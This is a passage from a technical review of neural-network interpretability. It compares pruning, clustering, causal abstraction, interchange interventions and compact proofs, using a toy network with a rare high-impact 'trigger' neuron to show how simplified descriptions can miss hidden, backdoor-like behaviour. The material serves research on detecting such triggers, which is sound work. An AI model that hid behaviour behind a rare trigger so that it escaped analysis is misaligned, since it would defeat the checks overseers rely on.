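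The rotation has the opposite effect on clustering. Merging h3 and h4 caused a large error in the original coordinates, but merging h3′ and h4′ adds none because their readout weights are now equal. So after the rotation, pruning should keep both neurons, but clustering can safely replace them with one. These results are compatible because merging keeps the sum of the two neurons' contributions, while pruning discards the contribution of any neuron it removes.

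Rescaling does not change the effects of ablation or the mutual information, but it moves the trigger's mode from last place to first. It also changes which neurons are closest together, which happens to produce a much better clustering. Scores based on weight size change too, because the outgoing weight of h4 falls from 10 to 0.1. This is below the 0.17 of h1 and h2, so magnitude pruning would now remove the trigger before either duplicate.

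Only the layer as a whole keeps the same mutual information under both changes. After rotation, each neuron determines both b and r, so choosing neurons by their individual information is as sensitive to rotation as pruning is. Canonical correlations between the whole layer and a target also stay the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates.

### Which changes a ReLU layer allows

Neurons in the example are linear, so both changes give another valid network of the same kind. Most real neurons apply a non-linear function, and this limits which changes the readout can undo. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, ask for which invertible matrices A there is another matrix B with

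σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x,

where σ is the non-linear function applied to each neuron. When such a B exists, the next layer can cancel it and the network's output stays the same.

A can be any invertible matrix for a linear layer, but for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, it can only reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number. Doubling a neuron's input doubles its ReLU output, so rescaling is a symmetry.

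Rotating the values that enter a ReLU layer can erase information. Suppose two ReLU neurons receive (1, −1) on one input and (0, 0) on another. Their activations are (1, 0) and (0, 0), so the next layer can distinguish the inputs. If we first rotate the values 45 degrees clockwise, the neurons receive (0, −1.41) and (0, 0). Their activations are then (0, 0) for both inputs, and no change to the next layer can restore the difference.

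An analyst can still rotate the activations after the ReLU and undo the rotation before the next layer. This is a valid way to describe the activation space, but each new coordinate mixes the outputs of several ReLUs, so it no longer corresponds to a single neuron.

Other common activation functions also rule out rotation. *Relative Representations* (2024) includes the sigmoid and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, among the functions that allow only reordering neurons and scaling each one separately. Scaling is more restricted for these two functions than for ReLU. For example, GELU turns 1 into 0.84 and 2 into 1.95, so doubling the input doesn't exactly double the output.

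Ablation depends on the choice of coordinates, but this is less of a problem in a ReLU layer because the architecture makes the neurons the natural coordinates. The dependence of kernel eigenvalues on scale is more serious, because two ReLU networks can compute the same function with the same neurons and still have their modes in a different order.

Godfrey and colleagues tested the theory on a small convolutional network. They transformed one layer, froze everything up to that point, and retrained the later layers. A random rotation reduced accuracy much more than a random reordering and rescaling did.

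They also measured how many units matched a predefined visual concept. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the number fell as they rotated away from the neurons. In a version without a ReLU on the outputs of its residual blocks, rotation made no difference, and in ConvNeXt, which also lacks an activation function there, the number rose. These two networks had far fewer matching units before rotation, so the comparison is imperfect. But it supports using neurons as units only where a non-linear function acts on them separately. It gives no reason to prefer individual coordinates of a language model's shared internal state, to which layers add their outputs.

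Separately trained networks differ by more than the order and scale of their neurons. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a connection that could only reorder and rescale channels. Accuracy fell by less than 10 points at all but one layer. With an unrestricted linear connection, it barely fell. Much of the difference is therefore a relabelling of neurons, but part of it involves mixing them, so a pruning result for one network may have no neuron-by-neuron counterpart in the other.

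Normalising each neuron's activations before comparing them removes the dependence on scale. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes a similarity measure that becomes invariant to the ReLU symmetries in this way. In the four-neuron example, normalising gives eigenvalues of 2 for a and 1 each for b and the trigger, so b and the trigger are tied. It would also promote a neuron whose small fluctuations were pure noise as much as it promotes the trigger.

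Training can also determine the scale. Godfrey and colleagues note that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduces the freedom to rescale. The weights into and out of h4 must have a product of 10, and the sum of their squares is smallest when both are 3.16. If weight decay balanced the whole example this way, it would also shrink the unused weight into h3 to zero. If we count the readout weights and the four original input weights as parameters, the eigenvalues would then be 2 for a, 0.2 for the trigger and 0 for b, which is the order we want. But if we count all twelve possible input weights, b's eigenvalue is again far above the trigger's, at 11 against 0.21.

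### Clustering a random walk on the tangent kernel

*Fruit of Preterition* combines clustering with spectral truncation. It is a response to the agenda of Greenspan and colleagues, and aims to let a gap in the spectrum determine the number of groups. The procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the tangent kernel over inputs, or its counterpart JᵀJ over parameters.
2. Turn it into similarities that are never negative, for instance by taking the absolute cosine between each pair of gradients.
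3. Divide each row by its sum, so that the entries become the probabilities of a random walk that usually steps between similar units.
4. Count the eigenvalues close to 1 before the first clear gap. A tight group traps the walk for a long time, and each such trap adds one eigenvalue near 1.
5. Use the corresponding eigenvectors to give every unit a share in each group.

The last step uses PCCA+, a method Deuflhard and Weber published in 2005 for studying molecules that stay in one shape for a long time before switching to another. If the groups were completely separate, the leading eigenvectors would be constant within each group. Plotting every unit by its values on those eigenvectors would place each group at one corner of a triangle, or its higher-dimensional equivalent. When the groups are weakly linked, most units lie near a corner and ambiguous ones lie in between. A unit's position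 determines its share in each group, and these shares are never negative and add up to 1.

The procedure works well on the readout weights of the four-neuron network. The gradients for h1 and h2 have a cosine of 1, and every other pair has a cosine of 0, so the walk has eigenvalues 1, 1, 1 and 0. The gap after the third eigenvalue gives the groups {h1, h2}, {h3} and {h4}. Rescaling h4 doesn't change these groups, because cosines don't depend on scale.

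Taking the absolute value of the cosine fails on the inputs because two inputs with opposite values of a have nearly opposite gradients. Their cosine is close to −1, so its absolute value is close to 1. Every input then looks similar to every other, and the method finds one group. If we instead replace negative cosines with zero, the method finds two groups, one for each value of a. Inputs with the trigger join the group that shares their value of a.

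According to the post, normalising the rows disturbs the match between the eigenvalues of JJᵀ and JᵀJ, but the leading gap should mostly survive. In this example it doesn't, since the same network gives three groups of parameters but only one or two groups of inputs.

Small samples would also hide small groups in noise. Over 100 inputs, the average absolute cosine between two unrelated gradients is about 0.08. With 1,000 such units, these chance similarities add up to about 80 in each row of the similarity matrix, compared with 1 for the unit's similarity to itself. The walk would therefore leave its unit about 99 per cent of the time.

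The post reports no experiments, so the evidence so far is the established mathematics of its components. The author suspects that groups of parameters look tangled because a parameter can belong to different circuits on different inputs, and proposes testing this by clustering the inputs and then recomputing JᵀJ within each cluster. If the suspicion is right, the groups should be clearer there than in the full data. The author acknowledges that shared gradients are only correlational evidence of a shared computation, and that confirming one would require ablation.

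A variation in the same post would group states that lead to the same predictions, even if they look different. This is closer to the aim of the information bottleneck. Ordinary PCCA+ no longer applies because prediction runs only from past to future, so the author suggests a generalised version.

### Merging and mode removal in recorded neurons

Researchers have applied both merging and mode removal to the same recordings of a mouse hippocampus to study how the statistics of activity change as the description gets coarser. Meshulam and Bialek review the results in *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons*.

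To merge neurons, the researchers paired the two most correlated ones, added their activities, and repeated this with the remaining neurons until all were paired. They then paired the sums in the same way, producing clusters of 4, 8 and eventually 256 neurons. The variance of a cluster's activity grew with its size K as K^1.4. The exponent would be 1 for independent neurons and 2 for perfectly correlated ones. The chance that a whole cluster was silent and the time over which its activity stayed correlated also followed simple laws.

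To remove modes, they kept only the strongest 64, 32, 16 or 8 principal components of clusters of 128 neurons. The distribution of the remaining activity hardly changed in the last steps. It was far from the Gaussian that weakly correlated neurons would produce. The distribution from merging also settled into a non-Gaussian form.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because both methods use the same correlations and the 128-neuron clusters came from the merging procedure. The two methods can also be compared numerically. The review reports that the exponents for correlation time are consistent, though with large error bars. However, its values imply an exponent of 0.71 × 0.37 ≈ 0.26 for merged clusters, while the measured one is 0.16 ± 0.02, so they agree roughly at best.

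Other groups have since found similar scaling with different recording techniques, in 16 regions of the mouse brain and in species from worms to macaques. Nicoletti and colleagues (2020) applied both procedures to a simulated model in which active units switch on their neighbours. They found that the variance from merging scaled in a slightly unusual way even away from the critical point, with which physicists would normally associate such scaling. The shape of the distribution was a more reliable sign of the critical point, because under both methods it stayed non-Gaussian there and became Gaussian elsewhere.

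A different objection is that hidden common inputs could produce the same scaling. Morrell and colleagues (2021) proposed a model in which neurons don't influence one another and respond only to shared signals that the experimenter can't see.

If a single shared signal contributes variance 0.03 to each neuron and independent noise contributes 1, the summed activity of a cluster of K neurons has variance 0.03K² + K. Between clusters of 1 and 256 neurons, this variance grows with an average exponent of about 1.4, as in the mouse. But the local exponent rises from 1.03 to 1.88 over that range, whereas the measured curve is close to a straight line on a log-log plot. Several signals shared by groups of different sizes could make the calculated curve straighter.

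Meshulam and Bialek reply that such models don't explain why the exponents are so similar across animals. They also argue that models with a few Gaussian signals usually leave a gap in the eigenvalues, which rules out precise scaling. A model in which the mouse's position is the only shared signal also fails, showing a visible break at clusters of about 18 neurons. These are good arguments against the simplest versions, but they don't exclude every arrangement of hidden signals. They also come from researchers defending their own interpretation.

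The objection is even harder to avoid in an artificial network. Neurons in the same feedforward layer don't influence one another, so their correlations all come from shared inputs. If an analyst merged such neurons and found clean scaling, the scaling could simply reflect the structure of the dataset. Repeating the analysis on an untrained network with the same inputs would help show how much of the scaling comes from training.

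## Whether a simplified description holds on new inputs and under intervention

A simplified description of a network may match the network on average over familiar data, on unfamiliar data, or after someone changes the network's internal variables. Familiar data are the easiest to test on, but a good match there doesn't guarantee a match in the other two cases.

Dropping the trigger from the four-neuron example shows what can go wrong with new data. The simplified output is ŷ = a, so the error is 10r:

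| Inputs with the trigger | Mean squared error | Outputs exactly right | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 99% | 10 |
| 10% | 10 | 90% | 10 |

The two rows use the same network and description but different inputs, so the average error at one trigger rate is a poor predictor of the average error at another. The largest error is 10 at both rates.

A description can also match the network on every possible input and still fail when someone changes a neuron's activation. Suppose we delete h2 and double the outgoing weight of h1, which gives ŷ = h1/3 + 10·h4. This matches the original network on all eight combinations of a, b and r. If we then set h1 to −3 on an input with a = 1 and no trigger, the original network outputs −1/2 + 1/2 = 0, because h2 keeps its old activation, while the simplified one outputs −1. Someone using the simplified network to choose which neuron to edit would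 expect h1 to have twice its real effect.

### Simplified transformers on unfamiliar data

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues ran the most direct test on new data in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023). They simplified parts of small transformers, put the simplified parts back, and checked whether the outputs still matched the original models' outputs on inputs unlike the training data.

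Their first task used Dyck languages, which consist of strings of balanced brackets such as "([])". The training set had 200,000 sentences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The models had two layers, with one attention head per layer, and had to predict closing brackets. The researchers scored only brackets that closed at least ten positions after they opened.

They then built test sets that differed from the training data in specific ways:

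- Seen structures had the same sequences of opening and closing brackets as training sentences, but with different bracket types.
- Unseen structures had new sequences within the same maximum depth.
- Unseen depths came from a language that allowed nesting up to 20 deep.

The original models were perfect on familiar structures, almost perfect on unseen ones and about 75 per cent accurate on unseen depths. The first layer seemed to compute how deeply nested each position was, and the second seemed to use that depth to find the most recent unclosed bracket.

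Friedman and colleagues simplified the second step. An attention head compares a "query" at the current position with a "key" at each earlier position, and attends most to the positions whose keys best match the query. The researchers collected keys and queries from 1,000 training sentences and simplified them in two ways. One kept only the k directions with the largest singular values. The other ran k-means on the keys and queries separately, then replaced each key or query with its nearest cluster centre.

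With only four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on seen structures. On unseen structures, its predictions differed considerably from the original's, although the original still got almost everything right. Clustering produced the same kind of gap. The sentences with seen structures were also short, with at most 30 brackets, so the researchers split the unseen structures into short and long sentences at a length of 32.

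The errors suggest what the simplification removed. The leading directions captured coarse features, such as the parity of the depth (odd or even). At shallower depths, both the original model and an eight-direction version tended to make mistakes by attending to brackets two levels too high or too low, as one would expect from a model that tracks parity better than exact depth. At depths 11 and 12, the original often succeeded where the eight-direction version failed. An analyst who studied only the simplified model could explain some familiar mistakes reasonably well but would underestimate what the original could do.

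A third simplification made the head attend entirely to its highest-scoring key instead of spreading its attention over several. It requires no data to fit, and it matched the original on every test set except unseen depths, where it was slightly more accurate. This is still a mismatch, and arguably a worse one for safety than lower accuracy, because someone relying on the simplified model would expect the original network to succeed on inputs where it fails.

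The second task, predicting the next character in code, was closer to practical use. The researchers trained four-layer models on Java functions and tested them on more deeply nested Java and on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one attention head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same, using only cases the original model got right. Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on the other languages. Deeper nesting made no noticeable difference, possibly because human-written code has other clues about which bracket comes next.

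The gap was larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function than for whitespace and keywords. Simplifying one head to 16 directions reduced agreement on repeated names to 75 per cent in Java and to as low as 61 per cent in unseen languages. This head appeared to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what followed it. Copying depends on matching the right name precisely, so losing fine detail would plausibly damage it.

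Friedman and colleagues expect that including unfamiliar data when choosing the directions or clusters would help in some cases, but this requires knowing in advance what that data will look like. It also doesn't remove the bias towards easy features that Lampinen and colleagues found, because a feature can occur often in the sample and still account for little of the variance.

The models were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. They suggest that simplifying a whole circuit might cause larger gaps. Drori's pruned circuits from 2026 had a similar problem, though the method of simplification was different. They often failed on sentences with two names of the same gender.

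### Causal abstraction

Testing on more inputs can't detect the error with h1 and h2, because their activations agree on every input. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple model remains correct under changes to the detailed model it describes. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) proposes it as a common foundation for interpretability methods.

The theory needs two maps. One, τ, converts a complete state of the network into a state of the coarse model. The other, ω, converts a change to the network into the corresponding change to the coarse model. The coarse model is valid if, for every change I that ω covers,

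τ(state of the network after I) = state of the coarse model after ω(I).

In other words, setting a variable and then simplifying must give the same result as simplifying and then setting it.

The usual way to test this is an interchange intervention, which sets part of the network to the value it has on a different input. Take the coarse model y = A + 10T for the four-neuron example, where A stands for h1 and h2 together and T stands for h4:

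1. Run the network on a "source" input with a = −1 and the trigger present. Record h1 = h2 = −3.
2. Take a "base" input with a = 1 and no trigger. Its normal output is 1.
3. Run the base input again with h1 and h2 set to −3. The output is −1/2 − 1/2 + 0 = −1.
4. In the coarse model, start from the base values A = 1 and T = 0, and replace A with the source's value, −1. The output is again −1.

The two agree. If we had matched A with h1 alone, step 3 would have given 0 and the test would have failed. So the test correctly identifies the pair of neurons, rather than either one alone, as the unit that carries a.

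Geiger and colleagues work through a less trivial case. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm computes whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. For the base input (triangle, triangle, triangle, square), only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". For the source input (square, triangle, triangle, triangle), the first pair doesn't match. Copying that result into the base computation leaves two pairs that don't match, so the answer should become "true". In their hand-built network, giving the four neurons that represent the first pair their values from the source input does change the answer to "true".

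Three shapes give 81 possible inputs, so changing both intermediate results at once allows 81³ = 531,441 combinations of one base and two sources. Geiger and colleagues provide code that verifies the match for this small network, but checking every combination is impractical in larger networks. Researchers instead report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of tested interventions on which the two models give the same output. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) points out that researchers usually estimate this accuracy from randomly sampled inputs.

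Intervention tests on randomly sampled inputs can also miss rare cases. Suppose the coarse model is y = A, with no trigger. After an interchange of h1 and h2, its output is right whenever the base input has no trigger, so its true accuracy is 99 per cent, and it can easily get a perfect score on a hundred random tests. An intervention test therefore complements a test on new inputs but can't replace it.

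The theory also clarifies what clustering and pruning discard. Geiger and colleagues show that any simplification of this type breaks down into three operations: marginalisation, variable merge and value merge. Marginalisation removes a variable but connects its causes directly to its effects, so its influence survives, whereas pruning removes the influence too. A variable merge treats several variables as one but keeps all their values, and a value merge then treats some of those values as the same. Grouping h3 with h4 therefore loses information only when we replace their two activations with an average.

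Most networks don't match a simplified description exactly, so the theory has an approximate version. The analyst chooses a distance between states, a distribution over interventions, and a way to summarise the distances, which can be a mean or a maximum (Geiger and colleagues). The mean and maximum correspond to the mean squared error and the largest error in the table above, and the mean again depends on how often the analyst samples each case.

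### Dormant pathways

An analyst may need to change a direction in activation space instead of a set of neurons. For example, after the 45-degree rotation of h3 and h4 in the previous section, each rotated neuron mixes b and r. Changing either neuron alone alters both variables, but changing only the neurons' sum, divided by √2, replaces r and leaves b intact.

The right direction is rarely obvious. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to look for directions that make interchange interventions succeed. In one experiment, the method found an alignment with 100 per cent accuracy.

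Makelov, Lange and Nanda's *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) argues that such a search can find directions the network doesn't normally use. Its example has one input x, three hidden neurons with activations (x, 0, x), and outgoing weights 0, 2 and 1. The output is 0 + 0 + x = x. The first neuron varies but has no effect on the output, so it is causally disconnected. The second is always zero but would affect the output if it changed, so it is dormant. Only the third carries x to the output.

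Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and replace the component of its activations along the sum of the first two neurons with the component from x = 5. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 0 + 4 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had replaced the third neuron's activation. This happens because the first neuron's activation differs between the two inputs and the second neuron's activation affects the output.

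The same thing can happen in the four-neuron example. Take two inputs with the same a and no trigger, the first with b = −1 and the second with b = 1. Replacing the first input's activations with the second's along the sum of h3 and h4 raises h3 from −1 to 0 and h4 from 0 to 1. The output rises by 10, although b never affects it in normal operation. An analyst whose sample contained no triggers might conclude that b has a large effect on the output.

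Makelov and colleagues looked for this problem in GPT-2 Small on the indirect object task. They swapped activations between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names, with the aim of making the model choose the wrong name. Their main measure was the fall in the model's preference for the correct name, where 0 per cent means no change and 100 per cent means that the preference disappears on average:

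| What they replaced | Fall in preference | Predictions that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One direction in the eighth neuron layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole neuron layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the shared internal state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole shared internal state | 123.6% | 54.8% |

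In the neuron layer, replacing one direction had a substantial effect, but replacing the whole layer had a slight opposite effect. If the layer normally carried the order of the names, replacing all of it should have worked too. This discrepancy doesn't occur in the shared internal state, so Makelov and colleagues present that case as a successful use of the same search method.

This layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space are disconnected, meaning they have no effect on what it writes. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so the method's success provides little evidence about what the layer learned in training.

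They found the same pattern when they changed a model's answers to factual questions, such as where the Eiffel Tower is. They also showed that a common technique for editing facts is closely related to changing a single direction. This could explain an earlier finding that editing works even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Earlier weights determine the directions in which activations vary, and there is no reason to expect those directions to exclude the ones that later weights ignore. It is therefore normal for a direction to have a disconnected part (a component that later weights ignore), and in their view the interventions reveal real facts about distributed representations.

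They also argue that the test rejects good directions. In the three-neuron network, the third neuron is clearly the right one, but its direction (0, 0, 1) has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that replacing activations along the remaining direction achieves only 20 per cent of the original effect, so the output becomes 1.8 instead of 5.

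That figure depends on using the remaining vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define the replacement along a line, which requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling the remaining vector to that length gives the full output of 5. But the misleading direction also gives 5 in this version of the test. Because the three-neuron network has only one output, removing the disconnected part always leaves the same line, so the test can't distinguish good directions from bad ones. The test can be informative in GPT-2, where the layer writes to many dimensions.

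Wu and colleagues also object that the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. They argue that an intervention that changes 4.2 per cent of predictions has failed to find any relevant structure, especially as the model gets 91.6 per cent of the task right. In a study of another language model, Alpaca, they saw accuracies of about 85 per cent. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually contribute to a prediction, so an intervention on one of them that removes half of the model's preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

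The disagreement is partly about what a successful intervention should establish. A dormant pathway works as well as any other for controlling the output, but if the aim is to explain how the network normally computes its answer, the result for the whole layer is strong evidence against this direction. The layer could still contain two signals that normally cancel and that the intervention separates. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but find it implausible that such pairs exist in every layer where the search would succeed.

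### From separation of scales to a guarantee

Tests on new inputs and interventions can expose a bad description, but passing them doesn't rule out failures on cases nobody tried. Greenspan and colleagues hope that separation of scales could eventually provide such an assurance. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Training organises a network's features from coarse to fine along some natural scale, down to a limited resolution.
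2. An analyst can find that scale and build a tool whose cutoff follows it.
3. Given the coarse features, changes to the finer ones can move the chosen observable by at most ε.
4. The observable captures the behaviour that the analyst is worried about.
5. Therefore, nothing in the discarded detail, including a rare or adversarial fluctuation, can change that behaviour by more than the corresponding amount.

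The conclusion follows if the premises hold, but the support for them varies:

| Premise | Where it has support | Status for neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Features have a natural order from coarse to fine | Physical systems with a distance or energy scale; diffusion models, whose designers impose a noise scale | A conjecture in general, with spectral gaps and low-variance directions as partial evidence |
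| A tool can follow that order | Established methods for physical systems | An open problem, since the natural scale is unknown |
| Fine detail has a small, bounded effect | Proofs for many high-energy theories and idealised materials; measurements in some other systems | Expected in toy models under restricted conditions, but not established for realistic networks |
| The observable captures the relevant behaviour | Depends on the application | A choice that the analyst has to justify |

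The argument depends mostly on the premise about bounded effects. Greenspan and colleagues think a weaker version, a probabilistic statement about how fine and coarse features vary together, is reasonably achievable. They would prefer a strict limit on the effect of every neglected component. Only the strict limit would cover a trigger that is extremely rare but has a large effect.

In the four-neuron network, removing a neuron changes the output by at most the absolute value of its outgoing weight times its largest absolute activation. This limit is 0 × 1 = 0 for h3, so we can safely ignore that neuron, but removing h4 could change the output by up to 10 × 1 = 10. The limits hold at any trigger rate, and we can calculate them without a sample that contains the trigger. But we need to know the largest possible activation, which is simple here because r is either 0 or 1. In a deep network,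 errors can also grow from layer to layer, as they do in the bounds for merged neurons.

Greenspan and colleagues also suggest an empirical check in which the analyst perturbs the directions that a method has discarded and measures how much the observable changes. Setting h4 to 1 by hand changes the output by 10, so this check could reveal the trigger even to someone who has never seen one. However, the activations alone don't show whether any input, however rare, could produce a given perturbed state. The change along the sum of h3 and h4 is misleading evidence about b, but it correctly shows that this part of the network can have a large effect. For a guarantee against rare failures, it is probably better to investigate such a direction than to dismiss it as dormant.

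### Four ways a scheme can fail

If discarding fine detail damages the observable, Greenspan and colleagues list four possible explanations:

- The scheme orders features along a scale that doesn't match the network's own hierarchy.
- The cutoff is in the wrong place for the features under study.
- The relevance criterion doesn't reflect the level of detail that the computation needs.
- The scheme has discarded a dangerously irrelevant feature, which shrinks under coarse-graining but still changes large-scale behaviour.

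The last term comes from physics, and a standard example is a simple model of a magnet. Its magnetisation m takes the value that minimises

f = −m² + u·m⁴,

where u is positive. The minimum is at m² = 1/(2u). If u is 0.5, the magnetisation is 1 in size, and if u is 0.005, it is 10. In a system with more than four spatial dimensions, u shrinks under repeated coarse-graining, so it seems natural to set it to zero. But then f has no minimum, and the predicted magnetisation becomes infinite. A small u is very different from no u at all.

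The trigger neuron h4 resembles such a feature because it looks negligible by activation size but has a large effect on the output. The resemblance is loose, since nobody has defined a repeated coarse-graining of this network under which h4 shrinks. The failure caused by removing h4 fits other explanations on the list equally well. Activation size could be the wrong scale or the wrong measure of relevance, so a single failure doesn't necessarily identify what to fix.

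Friedman and colleagues' result on attention heads is similarly ambiguous. Keeping four directions preserved the predictions on familiar sentences but not on unfamiliar ones. The cutoff may have been too low, or variance may have been a poor guide to which directions the computation needed. Varying the number of directions would help to separate these explanations. If performance on unfamiliar sentences recovers with only a few more directions, the cutoff was probably the problem, but if an important direction ranks near the bottom, the problem was probably ranking by variance.

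All four explanations also cover only damage that someone has observed, so they don't help an analyst whose tests never reveal the effect of removing h4.

### Proofs from explanations

Another way to get guarantees is to prove them from the network's actual weights. Gross and colleagues, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), use explanations of a network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a program, called a verifier, that takes the network's weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance. A good explanation should give a short proof and a bound close to the true accuracy.

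The simplest proof is to run the network on every input, which requires no understanding of the network but quickly becomes impractical. For example, finding the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63 involves 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. An explanation can shorten the proof by showing that the network behaves similarly across large groups of inputs. The proof has to allow for the worst possible error from anything the explanation leaves out.

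The four-neuron example shows how this penalises a poor explanation. Suppose an output counts as correct when it has the same sign as a. The true accuracy is 99.5 per cent, because the output is wrong only when the trigger appears and a is −1:

| Explanation | Accuracy it can prove with 1% triggers | With 10% triggers |
|---|---|---|
| The output is a, plus an unexplained error of up to 10 | 0% | 0% |
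| The output is a, plus an error of up to 10 when the trigger is present | 99% | 90% |
| The output is a + 10r | 99.5% | 95% |

The explanation in the first row has a mean squared error of only 1 at the lower trigger rate, but it proves nothing, because an error of 10 could reverse the sign of any output. Stating when the error can occur makes the bound useful, even if the error itself is unknown. The last two columns also show that "worst-case" applies to the unexplained part of the network. The accuracy is still an average over a specified input distribution and has to be recalculated when that distribution changes.

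Gross and colleagues tested the method on one-layer, attention-only transformers that had learned to find the largest number in a list. They found preliminary evidence that more understanding led to shorter proofs. They also found that the gap between a bound and the true accuracy could measure how faithful the explanation was. This measure is stricter than average error on a sample, because omitting rare cases from an explanation can't improve its score.

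The results are still far from practical use. The networks lacked the neuron layers and normalisation steps found in ordinary language models. Gross and colleagues couldn't substantially shorten the part of the proof about the information that attention copies between positions, and their proofs didn't lead to qualitatively new insights. *Evaluating Explanations* cites two later papers on the method, from 2024 and 2025, and argues that compact proofs favour explanations that are both accurate and simple.

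The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors, which are small differences between the explanation and the weights that follow no describable pattern. As with merged neurons, a proof has to allow for the worst case of all of them together, so the bound gets looser as they accumulate. Separation of scales would help if it held, because it would explain why many small errors have a small total effect. Neither approach has yet explained this for a realistic network.

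Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical effect of these errors heuristically instead of assuming the worst case. This would probably give much tighter bounds, since errors without a pattern often cancel out. But if an analyst mistook a rare trigger for patternless error, the trigger would barely affect the estimate, just as it barely affects an average over familiar data.
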